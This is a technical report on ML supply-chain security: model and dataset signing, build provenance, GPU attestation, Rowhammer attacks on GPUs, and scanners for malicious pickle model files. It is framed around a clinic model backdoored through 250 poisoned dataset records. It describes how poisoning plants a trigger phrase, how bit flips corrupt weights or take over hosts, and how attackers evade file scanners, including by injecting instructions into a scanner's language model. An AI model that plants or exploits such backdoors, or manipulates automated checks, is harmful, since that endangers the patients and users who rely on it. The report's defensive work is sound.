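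Deleting a signing key after use prevents its later theft, but a thief can still take over the signer's account. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a case where 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens were found, some of which could have let a stranger upload models under the owner's name. The public log also reveals that a certain account signed something at a certain time, which a company preparing a secret release may want to hide. OpenSSF's format lets such a company run a private copy of Sigstore, though outsiders then can't monitor the log.

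### The argument for a public log

In a 2025 position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Meiklejohn and colleagues argued for logging model signatures. They reason that nobody has managed to prevent malware or stolen passwords in general, so detection is the more realistic aim. Their precedent comes from the web, where in 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. The industry responded with Certificate Transparency, a system that publicly logs every certificate issued. An issuer can still issue a false certificate, but the website's owner can find it in the log.

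Sigstore's log works the same way for models. Its operator can add entries but can't quietly remove or alter them. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and repeats this until one root hash remains. The signer can prove that the log contains an entry by supplying only the neighbouring hash at each level. For a log of a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes, or one kilobyte, which the recipient can check without going online.

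An attacker who sends the clinic a special version of a model must therefore either leave it out of the log, so the check fails, or sign it in public, where the developer can see it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name. The log doesn't stop the employee, so the protection depends on somebody at the company reading the entries under its name. If nobody does, the clinic's check passes just as it would with a stolen key.

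Meiklejohn and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that signing adds too much overhead, and they respond with timings, which are convincing. The second is that AI tools are changing too fast for a standard. They reply that registries can adopt signing without waiting for other software to settle. The third is that open models have more urgent problems. They reply that attackers are already exploiting weaknesses in the supply chain, but this is a weaker argument for signing in particular, because several of the attacks the researchers list would still work if everything were signed. Someone who uploads malware under a name resembling Meta's can sign it as themselves, and the signature helps only users who know which account Meta really uses.

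### What build provenance adds

Google (2023) explains that a signature lets users verify that nobody has tampered with or replaced a model's files, while SLSA provenance adds what is in the files and how they were built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording this information. Its original scale ran from a basic record of how a program was built, at level 1, to sealed builds with two-person review, at level 4, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

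The difference mattered in the SolarWinds attack of 2020, when the software company's customers installed updates containing a backdoor. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helps to lead the OpenSSF project, notes that the malicious libraries carried a valid signature. CoSAI cites the case as an example of leaked signing keys, but *SLSA for Models* describes it as tampering with the build, which fits HiddenLayer's account better. A public log might have exposed a thief using the company's key, but it would not have shown that the company itself was signing a program intruders had already altered. A trustworthy record of the build might have revealed the alteration, if somebody had compared that record with the source code.

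*SLSA for Models in GitHub Actions* is a proof of concept in which a developer trains a model on GitHub's automated build service. The service produces a level 3 provenance record, which a user checks with a separate program. The record is harder to fake than a developer's own description because the build service writes it. But training a language model takes weeks on thousands of accelerators, a much larger scale than this demonstration, and evidence about the hardware would have to come from the chips.

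Neither kind of record covers the route from the developer to the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that a signed file uploaded to two registries has the same signature in both, and that SLSA leaves distribution out of scope. The route matters little to a user who checks both the bytes and the signer. It matters more to a company whose private model shares a name with a public one and who wants to be sure its software fetches the private one.

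### Chaining claims from dataset to fine-tuned model

CoSAI proposes that publishers sign three kinds of claim about a model: that it has a certain hash, that somebody made it by a certain process from certain inputs, and that it has some other property, such as a test score. Every claim names the person or organisation making it. The recipient decides whether to trust that claimant, then checks the signature, and only then relies on the content.

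Claims of the second kind can be chained. The dataset's maintainer signs the dataset, and the base model's developer signs the four weight files. The clinic checks both, fine-tunes the model, and signs a new claim: "We made the model with this root hash from that base model and that dataset." CoSAI wants a new signature as soon as possible after every fine-tuning, compression or other change, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication.

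ralphbean, a contributor to OpenSSF's project, suggests a way to keep such statements together in *OMS model signature and other attestations*. The signature, the SLSA record and the bill of materials can all use one format and refer to the same root hash. In a second proposal, ralphbean follows a model from its original training to Hugging Face and on to a company's internal systems. Someone has to copy the statements along with the model at every move, or the chain breaks at the point where they forgot.

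CoSAI ranks chaining signatures as the second of three maturity levels, above plain signing, and admits that many suppliers will have nothing for the next signature to refer to. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* describes current methods as lacking an efficient way to bind signed claims about training data to the models derived from it. The clinic can sign a claim that it used a particular dataset, but the signature proves only that the clinic made the claim.

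Signing and checking are generally less developed for datasets than for models. OpenSSF's format can include datasets in a manifest, and *Sentry*, a research system, authenticates both datasets and models, but the launch announcement for OpenSSF's program listed dataset signatures as future work.

### How C2PA's guidance differs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for Content Credentials, signed records that show how somebody made or edited a photograph or video. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to datasets and models. Weights and text datasets can't carry a credential inside the file as a photograph can, so their publisher puts it in a separate file that contains the data's hash and a link to the data.

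C2PA's format records the provenance chain through what it calls ingredients. A fine-tuned model's credential lists the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients. A dataset's ingredients can be individual images with their own credentials, which may go back to the camera. C2PA also covers add-on weights, which work only with a base model, but it has no guidance yet for systems that combine several models.

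The largest difference is that C2PA's credentials also cover the model's output, while OpenSSF's signature covers only the model's files. If the clinic attached a credential to every urgency rating, naming the model that produced it, staff could later identify the ratings that came from the affected version.

OpenSSF's format is simpler for checking a download, and CoSAI recommends it, arguing that C2PA and other alternatives do more than a model signature needs. One example in the C2PA guidance lists two files and labels the hash of the first as SHA-1, an old algorithm for which researchers have produced different files with the same hash. Publishers should use SHA-256 for every file, as the example does for the second.

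### A correctly signed model trained on poisoned data

Suppose everyone in the clinic's case follows the best advice. The maintainer signs revision 14 of the dataset, unaware that somebody has already planted the 250 records. The clinic downloads the dataset and the four weight files, and every hash and signature is correct. It fine-tunes the model and signs the result, with a claim that names the dataset and the original model. A second clinic receives the model and checks the entire chain.

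Every check passes and every statement in the chain is true, but if the backdoor took hold, the second clinic's copy will still rate an emergency as "not urgent" when a message contains the odd phrase. Google (2025) attaches a similar condition to model signing, saying that users can trust the model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, but the data must be trustworthy too.

C2PA suggests checking a dataset's hash to verify that a poisoning attack hasn't modified it. Like TAIBOM's hashes, this check catches only changes made after signing, for instance on a mirror site. It is often easier for an attacker to contribute bad records before signing, since public datasets accept contributions.

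The signatures do become useful once the maintainer's warning arrives. Because the clinic's copy matched the signed manifest, the planted records must already have been in revision 14 when the maintainer signed it. Everyone else whose copy passed the check has them too, and nobody needs to investigate the clinic's download. If the clinic's copy had failed the check, the maintainer would also have had to consider whether somebody had attacked the clinic alone.

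Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose a method for developers who keep their training data secret. The developer publishes a short cryptographic commitment to the whole dataset and can later prove whether it contains a given record without revealing the rest. The developer of the clinic's base model could then show whether these 250 records were also in the original training data, which the clinic couldn't determine itself. Computing a commitment to 100 million records took 96 seconds in the researchers' test. The proof covers only exact matches, so a planted record with one extra space would count as absent. It also can't show that the developer committed to the data it actually trained on. The researchers leave that to special hardware or to methods that are still too slow for large models.

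### Converted copies

The developer's signature doesn't cover a converted copy of the model. The person who made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai explain that this new signature only proves who published the copy. It doesn't connect the file to the developer's weights, so a dishonest converter could add a backdoor and still sign the result validly.

Their remedy is for the converter to sign a list of everything that went into the conversion: the hash of the original weights, the settings, the calibration data and the software environment. Anybody can then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This works only if honest conversions produce identical files, and often they don't. When Liu and Tsai converted one model on two types of processor with the standard software, the files differed in three of four formats. The cause was a compiler option that merges a multiplication and an addition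 into one step, which changes the rounding. With the option off, the files matched in all four formats, and the effect on quality was too small to distinguish from zero in the one format they tested for it.

Many converters first run the model on sample text, called calibration data, to measure which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this step for one model from the same text, and none of the 186 sets of measurements came out identical. When they converted the model with their own measurements, 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the file changed. A converter therefore has to publish the measurements themselves and include their hash in the signed list.

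Repeating a conversion also can't reveal a fault in the developer's original weights. If they contain a backdoor that appears only after compression, an honest conversion will reproduce it exactly. For a small organisation such as the clinic, the simplest course is to verify the developer's files and convert them itself.

### Reused account names

Saraf and Balassiano reported a different kind of failure, in which a stranger reuses a model's registry name and software that fetches the model by name downloads the stranger's replacement without warning.

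Whether a signature check detects this depends on how the signature identifies the signer. If the original publisher signed with its own key or a company account at Google, the stranger's replacement fails the check because the stranger has neither. An unsigned replacement also fails if the user's software rejects unsigned models, but many programs would have to accept them because most models are unsigned.

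Signatures offer weaker assurance when a registry vouches for its own account names. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) recommends that registries do this so that they can sign each model automatically under the uploader's registry identity. If that identity is only a name, and the registry reassigns a deleted account's name, the new holder can obtain valid signatures under the old publisher's identity. A registry can avoid this by never reissuing names or by putting a permanent account number in the certificate.

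Users can also protect themselves without signatures by specifying the exact revision of a model to download, as the clinic's record does. A newcomer's repository wouldn't contain that revision, so the download would fail. The clinic would then have to find out why, which is much better than receiving the wrong model.

### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, which marks them as signed. It describes itself as the first major registry to do so. One of its examples is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA released those files, but a user who wants Meta to vouch for the contents still needs separate confirmation from Meta.

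Google's Kaggle, a registry for datasets and models, has tried signing uploads automatically. OpenSSF describes the signing format as integrated into Kaggle, but elsewhere in the same account calls the work an experiment and a prototype. This report therefore treats it as a trial until there is better evidence.

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with their own keys, a method that predates OpenSSF's format. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used it. They also note that PyPI, the main registry for Python software, abandoned a similar scheme because few publishers used it and recipients couldn't verify many of the signatures. Automatic signing would probably lead to more signed uploads on a registry, since publishers wouldn't have to do anything.

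Nobody appears to have published a count of how many users verify signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers have begun to sign models, but that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Manual checks are easy to skip, and Nguyen and colleagues found many projects that referred to a model even though a scanner had flagged it. NVIDIA could roughly estimate an upper limit for its own catalogue, because its users download signatures separately from models. If a model had 10,000 downloads and its signature had 50, at most about 0.5% of users could have checked the model that way.

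Signatures protect against a registry altering a model only for users who check them, so CoSAI overstates their effect when it writes that they completely eliminate this risk. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* proposes putting the check in the component that fetches the model before a service starts, so that an operator sets the rule once and every later download has to pass it.

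### Withdrawing a signature

A publisher can't withdraw a signature the way a registry deletes a file, because anyone who saved the model and its signature can still successfully check one against the other. But the publisher can change whether other people accept the result, and how to do that depends on what went wrong.

If a thief copies a publisher's long-lived signing key, the publisher has to announce that the key is no longer valid. Recipients then have reason to doubt every legitimate model signed with that key, because the thief can backdate a signature unless an independent service has recorded the time of signing. The publisher then has to sign all its models again with a new key. If an authority issued a certificate for the key, the authority can add it to a public list of revoked certificates, but this helps only if the recipient's program checks the list.

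Sigstore certificates expire within minutes, so there is usually none left to revoke. If somebody took over the developer's account for a weekend, the developer can search the log for that period and list the false signatures, leaving the earlier ones intact. But the entries stay in the log, and a program that checks only the developer's account name will keep accepting the false signatures, so users need an extra rule that rejects the listed hashes.

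In the clinic's case, the maintainer did sign revision 14 and nobody stole anything. Publishing a clean revision 15 doesn't make the old signature invalid. OpenSSF's format consists of a list of files, optional notes and a signature, with no separate notice of withdrawal. The maintainer could use CoSAI's general claims to sign a statement that the dataset with this root hash contains planted records. CoSAI also suggests that users reduce their trust in a claimant whose claim proves false, but that would be harsh on a maintainer who was deceived and then warned everyone.

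Such a statement has no effect until a user's software checks for it. The clinic should therefore keep its own list of rejected root hashes and have its software check the list before it verifies any signature. The first two entries would be the hashes of revision 14 of the dataset and the clinic's own Message sorter 1.0. Without them, an employee who restores the server from a backup next year will see "Verification succeeded" and start using the poisoned model again.

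## Checking accelerators and their firmware

The checks on the clinic's files end when a server loads the model's weights into the memory of accelerators. The clinic used 64 accelerators for its fine-tuning. They belong to a cloud provider, and nobody at the clinic has seen them.

Someone could have altered an accelerator's firmware, or a supplier could have delivered a counterfeit board or a cheaper one than the provider ordered. The memory could have a fault that another customer can trigger, or data could leak from one customer to the next. Researchers have demonstrated memory faults and leaks several times. There is little public evidence of altered firmware or counterfeit boards in AI data centres, although the maker's own check is designed to catch those two problems.

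### From a key in the chip to a checked report

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and the firmware it is running. NVIDIA says the result proves that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) and *EnclaveX* (2026) describe what happens in the chip, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the online services behind the check. Together they give these steps:

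1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. Whenever the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by hashing it. It mixes measurements with the secret to derive a second key, the attestation key, and signs that key with the first one.
3. The tenant's software sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
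4. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce, the versions of its driver and firmware, and 64 records, each with the hash of one piece of firmware or configuration. It signs the report with the attestation key.
5. The software follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate.
6. It fetches NVIDIA's reference manifests, which are signed lists of the correct hashes for each version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.
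7. It asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether the certificate that signed each manifest is still valid.

A counterfeit board can't produce a chain of certificates that ends at NVIDIA. A genuine chip with altered firmware can still produce one, but the firmware's hashes won't match the manifest.

The revocation check can return "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a field that gives the reason for any revocation. NVIDIA can withdraw bad firmware by revoking its certificate, while the maintainer of the clinic's dataset has no such way to withdraw revision 14. Every later check of that firmware then fails, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to switch to an unrevoked version of the driver or of the VBIOS, the card's start-up firmware. But a tenant who checks only on the first day of a rental won't learn about a certificate that NVIDIA revokes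 the next day.

A check can fail because of an expired certificate or a damaged manifest, so a failure doesn't prove tampering. If the failure persists, NVIDIA asks users to stop using that version and report the problem to the company and the machine's owner.

### What a passed check leaves open

NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the correct firmware hashes and decides which certificates to revoke. Customers can have another company, such as Intel, compare a chip's hashes with the published ones, but Intel still gets those hashes and the certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's list of hashes for GPUs, network cards and switches is public, and a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, explains how to query it. An outsider can therefore confirm that a chip runs the firmware NVIDIA released, but can't tell from the hashes whether that firmware is sound.

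None of the 64 records describes the chip's circuits. A GPU with a design flaw or a function its maker hid in the silicon would produce the same report as a GPU without one. Attestation therefore can't settle the dispute over alleged backdoors in NVIDIA chips.

The report also doesn't show where the machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points this out and adds that NVIDIA's method works only on data-centre products. It proposes instead identifying a GPU by small differences in its memory timing, which needs no key from the maker.

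Location matters because a GPU is only one part of a machine. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a tenant checks a signed statement from the main processor together with the GPU's report, and the GPU releases the keys for encrypted communication only after both pass. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University attacked the processor's half of this check by fitting a device between an Intel processor and its memory. They could then present another computer's GPU report as their own and run a workload without any protection. Intel (2025) replied that it had already declared such physical attacks out of scope. That may be reasonable for a processor maker, but a tenant still has to trust the cloud provider's staff, who have physical access to the machines.

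### Memory faults that another user can trigger

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed closely into rows. A program that reads one row very rapidly can drain charge from the neighbouring rows and flip bits it has no permission to access. Engineers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The attack flipped eight bits across four sections ("banks") of the card's memory. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, and flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655. Across five image-recognition models, a single flip reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%.

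Such an attack changes no files, so a hash of the clinic's weights on disk would still match the signed manifest. Reloading the model would remove the fault, unless the flip had happened during training. The clinic would then have hashed and signed a file that already contained the damaged weight.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) later demonstrated more serious attacks in *GPUBreach*. They flipped bits in the tables that control which parts of GPU memory a program may use, which let their program read and change everything on the card. The program read another user's cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. It also changed one instruction in a mathematical library, which reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero without changing their weights. Finally, it took control of the host computer.

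All of these attacks failed if the card's owner had switched on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. NVIDIA's version can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two, but three can mislead it into "repairing" the data to a wrong value. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced so many flips that pairs and triples began to appear. Their comparison covers five attacks:

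| Attack | Cards | Bit flips per gigabyte, ECC off | What the researchers achieved | Did ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of models | Yes |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 18 | Took control of the host | Yes |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Read keys and weights; took control of the host | Yes |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 | Took control of the host | Yes |
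| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | Crashed the card; took control of the host | No |

The counts are estimates from a few banks, and they vary between sources. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, while the comparison reports 94.8. It also lists the RTX 3060, a consumer card, as vulnerable, so the table doesn't include every vulnerable card.

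Across the four cards, the GPUThor team found 387 double flips and two triple flips. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error stopped every job on the card until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues calculated that a cloud machine under constant attack would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day. They also took control of the host with ECC on. Preparation took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. They used either the rare triple flips or the roughly ten milliseconds between an uncorrectable error and the card stopping. The second method worked only if the host's IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched off.

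The researchers did all this on a card they owned and did not share with anyone. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The researchers rented the other three cards from a provider that offered no way to switch ECC on.

The same attack flipped no bits on the other cards the team tried, which included the A10, L4, L40 and A30. These cards may not be vulnerable, or a different attack may work on them. The A30 is the most relevant to large AI systems because it uses the same chip design as the A100, a common data-centre GPU. The paper argues that ECC on the A100 would not stop a triple flip, but it doesn't show that an attacker can cause one on that GPU.

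Attestation wouldn't detect any of this, because a vulnerable card is genuine and runs genuine firmware. NVIDIA's attestation also doesn't cover workstation products, such as the four cards in the GPUThor tests.

Data can also leak between users without Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers recovered model outputs left in GPU memory or inferred a model's parameters by timing its computations.

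### When the maker, the operators and the tenants found out

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUHammer on 15 January 2025 and then informed Amazon, Microsoft and Google. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and asked them to hold back the attack code until 12 August. In a July notice, NVIDIA advised owners to make sure ECC was on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists seven product families that the advice covered, from Volta to Blackwell, and notes that Blackwell and Hopper cards with ECC built into the memory chips use it automatically.

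This was good advice against the attacks of the time, but not everybody followed it. On cards like the A6000, ECC slows some work by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. They told NVIDIA about their attack on 11 November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. Google paid them a $600 reward.

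NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon learned of GPUThor on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked the researchers to wait until 25 August and issued a notice on 21 August. The three large cloud companies therefore had almost four months' warning. A small provider would normally have had none, although the researchers warned the one whose rented cards had ECC off. According to The Next Web, the researchers plan to publish the attack code on 15 November.

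The new notice recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, because neither is enough alone. The OSG, a consortium that pools computing power for research, passed it on to its members the day the paper came out. Its message is a good model for other operators. OSG (2026) listed the four cards in which researchers had caused bit flips and two others its members had used, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti, noting that NVIDIA had not confirmed either of those two as vulnerable. It told administrators to start with machines that several users share. It also warned that a new driver would not fully fix the flaw, which had no CVE identifier. Operators who rely on scanners that search by CVE would probably miss it.

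Notices about software faults go out through more channels. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) relayed a group of NVIDIA bulletins a day after their release. The advisory covers three other products and doesn't mention the Rowhammer notice from the same week. Even a bulletin with a CVE identifier can fail to reach the product's owners. In the thread *Security Bulletin* on NVIDIA's developer forum, an owner of a DGX Spark, a small AI computer, describes finding a bulletin about it by chance. According to the reply, NVIDIA doesn't automatically repost bulletins on the forum.

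Tenants are worse off than owners because they may not know which card they are renting and usually can't change the host's settings. If an operator reads the notice and switches on ECC without telling anyone, its current tenants are safer, but last month's tenants never learn that they trained a model on an exposed card.

### Parts lists and failure records

According to NVIDIA's guidance, as OSG reports it, the risk depends partly on the memory chip. A buyer therefore needs to know who made the memory on the board, which the card's name may not reveal. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists a product's physical parts, much as an SBOM lists software. In 2023 CISA published *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management*, which gives vendors and buyers a consistent way to name parts, a format for describing them, and guidance on which details suit which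 purpose. Its fact sheet gives three reasons to want an HBOM: a part may be untrusted, compromised or hard to obtain.

If each card's bill of materials listed the memory's maker and part number, an operator could search its fleet for cards that use the same memory as the A6000.

Identifying the individual board that a tenant used requires a serial number, because a parts list describes only the product. Companies have understandable reasons to keep serial numbers private. A list of them reveals how many boards an operator owns and roughly when it bought them, and a counterfeiter could print genuine numbers on fake boards. Failure rates are also sensitive, since they affect what customers will pay and could embarrass the maker.

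Keeping failure records private has a cost, as the GPUThor experiments show. When an A6000 detects an uncorrectable error, it retires the affected row of memory and uses a spare. Each bank has eight spares. The ninth error sets a flag that makes the card eligible for return as defective, and the attack reached that point within 18 hours. An operator who saw only the flag would probably conclude that the card had worn out and send it back. A pattern, such as several cards failing soon after running jobs for the same customer, would appear only in the operator's records. If the customer moved between providers, it would appear only if the providers compared theirs. (A dishonest owner could also run the attack on purpose to get a new card, which gives NVIDIA a reason to want those records as well.)

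Operators could share error counts without serial numbers or customers' names. But Lin and colleagues warn that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops counting. If ECC miscorrects a triple bit flip, the card doesn't retire a row. A sudden rise in errors is a good reason to investigate, but a low count doesn't rule out an attack.

### The clinic's 64 accelerators

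The clinic's own checks depend on which cards it rented. If they are data-centre GPUs that support attestation, with eight to a machine, it needs 64 GPU reports and eight statements from the main processors. The GPU reports contain 4,096 records, which the software compares automatically. If they are A6000s, the clinic can't get a signed report and has to rely on what the driver shows.

| Question | What the clinic can check | What only the provider can supply |
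|---|---|---|
| Which cards are they? | The model name in the driver, or a signed identity if the card supports attestation | The board's parts list and serial number |
| Is the firmware genuine? | The attestation report, on supported cards | Which firmware the card ran before and after the rental |
| Is ECC on? | The setting in the driver | A change to the setting, if tenants can't make it |
| Have there been memory errors? | The error counter and the flag for a defective card | Resets, retired rows and errors over the card's whole life |
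| Is the IOMMU on? | Usually nothing | The host's configuration |
| Who else used the cards? | Usually nothing | Records of other tenants, at least as dates and a yes or no |
| Who could touch the machines? | Nothing | The building's access records |

During the rental, the clinic should save the reports from the day of the training run, with the nonces it sent, next to its record for Message sorter 1.0. By the time a warning arrives months later, the provider may have updated the firmware and rented the cards to somebody else, and a new report would describe the cards as they are at that point. With the saved reports, the clinic can ask NVIDIA's service whether the firmware they list has since lost its valid status.

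The provider's answers are harder to verify. A contract can require the provider to keep error logs for a year, to state whether anyone else used the cards at the same time, and to pass on any security notice about the cards to past and current tenants. A small tenant like the clinic may not be able to negotiate these terms, but it can ask about ECC and whether cards are shared before it chooses a provider.

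A random bit flip might make the clinic's model worse at everything, but it would be unlikely to make the model underrate only the messages that contain the planted phrase. An intruder with full control of the card could have done that deliberately, though planting records in a public dataset is far easier. If the clinic had rented A6000s with ECC off and then read the August notice, it would have more reason to worry about the hardware, but it would have no evidence of an attack and no way to rule one out. The clinic has to repeat the fine-tuning anyway, so it can use cards that it shares with nobody, turn on ECC and the IOMMU, and save the reports this time.

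## Collecting reports and confirming a compromise

Every signature, hash and attestation report in the clinic's files can be in order while its model underrates emergencies. Somebody first has to notice a problem and report it, and somebody else then has to find out whether the report is right. First reports come mainly from five kinds of source:

| Source | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss or leave out |
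|---|---|---|
| Registry scanners | Unsafe code in the file formats they support | Behaviour that a model has learned; private files |
| Outside researchers | New kinds of flaw in anything they can download | Private models, and public ones that nobody chose to study |
| Developers' bug reports | Crashes, odd output, unexpected network traffic | The cause, and any behaviour with a trigger that nobody types |
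| The supplier's own logs | Access to files, changes and large transfers | Intruders with valid passwords; whatever happens to a copy after it leaves |
| Intelligence agencies | An intruder's plans, or stolen material in an intruder's hands | Technical detail, which an agency may withhold to protect its sources |

The clinic's planted records could get past all five. They contain no code for a scanner to flag, patients are unlikely to type the unusual phrase by chance, and whoever added the records may have had permission to contribute to the dataset. The person most likely to find them is a researcher or maintainer who happens to read the data.

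### What developers notice

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, studied the security issues that developers report. They gathered 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub repositories. Only about 1% contained an explicit security word such as "vulnerability" or "CVE", so the researchers trained a small language model on 723 hand-labelled posts to find security discussions that didn't use such words. They found 312,868 security discussions in total and read a sample of 753 closely.

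Only 320 of the discussions, about one in a thousand, had a link to a CVE identifier. An organisation that follows only CVE notices would therefore miss nearly all of them, though the figure exaggerates the loss because the researchers count accidental faults as security issues. The largest group in their sample was software incompatibilities that caused crashes or instability, and few people would expect a CVE for those.

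The sample contained little about poisoning. The researchers attached 945 labels to problems with ordinary software and systems, 164 to problems with models and 77 to problems with data. Only 29 of those 77 concerned altered or low-quality data. They found 33 remedies for model problems and six for data problems, all six of which dealt with keeping data confidential. The low counts may mean that poisoning is rare, but developers would also have trouble recognising it.

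Developers caught the attack on Ultralytics, a widely used package for image recognition, in which attackers published versions that secretly installed cryptocurrency miners. Users reported a discrepancy in the package, developers of other programs found miners running in their applications, and the main discussion grew to more than 150 interactions. An entry in a vulnerability database, by contrast, can take up to 392 days. But people notice a miner because it slows down the computer, whereas a backdoor that changes one rating when a rare phrase appears uses no extra power.

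### Scanning model files for unsafe code

Some model files can run code as they load. Pickle, a common Python format, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the user's computer, including one that runs system commands. Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF hold only data. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%).

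A typical scanner reads a file's instructions without running them. It lists the functions the file would import and compares them with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. However, harmless and malicious files often import the same functions. For example, `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, can help an attacker, but loading many image-recognition models requires it.

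Hugging Face had a scan result for 8,859 of the pickle files. It labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found every one harmless. They also inspected another 685 pickle files that had no valid scan result and found them harmless. But these were popular files, and malicious files may be more common among obscure uploads.

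They then tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Each scanner's two error rates below cover only the files it could read.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
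| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

ModelScan's miss rate understates how many malicious files it failed to flag. It wrongly passed seven of the 92 and, judging by the percentages, couldn't read another nine, so it failed to flag 16 in total. It could probably read a larger share of an ordinary sample, because most of the files it couldn't read came from the part of the test that the researchers had built around gaps in existing scanning.

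DITTO loads a file through the same software that a user would, but simulates the risky instructions instead of running them. It records how the file would use each suspicious function, and a language model then checks whether that use fits normal loading. DITTO reduced one malicious file's 258 steps to two. The file imported `eval`, which runs text as code, and passed it the attacker's code.

The language model is also DITTO's weak point. When Qin and colleagues replaced the default model with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. With the default model, DITTO raised 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of them the model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. An attacker could also put instructions to the language model in the file. DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this, but the researchers concede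 that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. They also built both the scanner and the test used to evaluate it, so an independent trial would be useful.

Attackers can also evade scanners by packaging the pickle data so that the user's software finds it but the scanner doesn't. None of the three existing scanners could read any of seven such files. Another method is to change a table inside Python so that a harmless-looking code number in the file leads to a dangerous function. ModelScan read both of the researchers' examples of this and flagged neither.

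A registry can also label a file safe when no scanner has checked it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two attack files in a format called Skops, which none of Hugging Face's scanners supported. The site labelled both "Safe", though "Not scanned" would have been a better label. It also labelled harmless models "Unsafe" if they contained a Lambda layer, a feature for adding custom code, because it shows the most severe verdict from any of its scanners.

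### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a registry has 1,000,000 repositories, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. A scanner detects 90% of the malicious repositories and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing the whole list would take one person 1,815 hours, or about a year of work. The list also leaves out 100 malicious repositories.

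The number of flags is realistic. The security firm Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million Hugging Face repositories by April 2025, and Nguyen and colleagues counted 16,977 flagged models in its database in January 2026. That is at most about 1.2% of the repositories. These totals don't show how many of the flags were correct.

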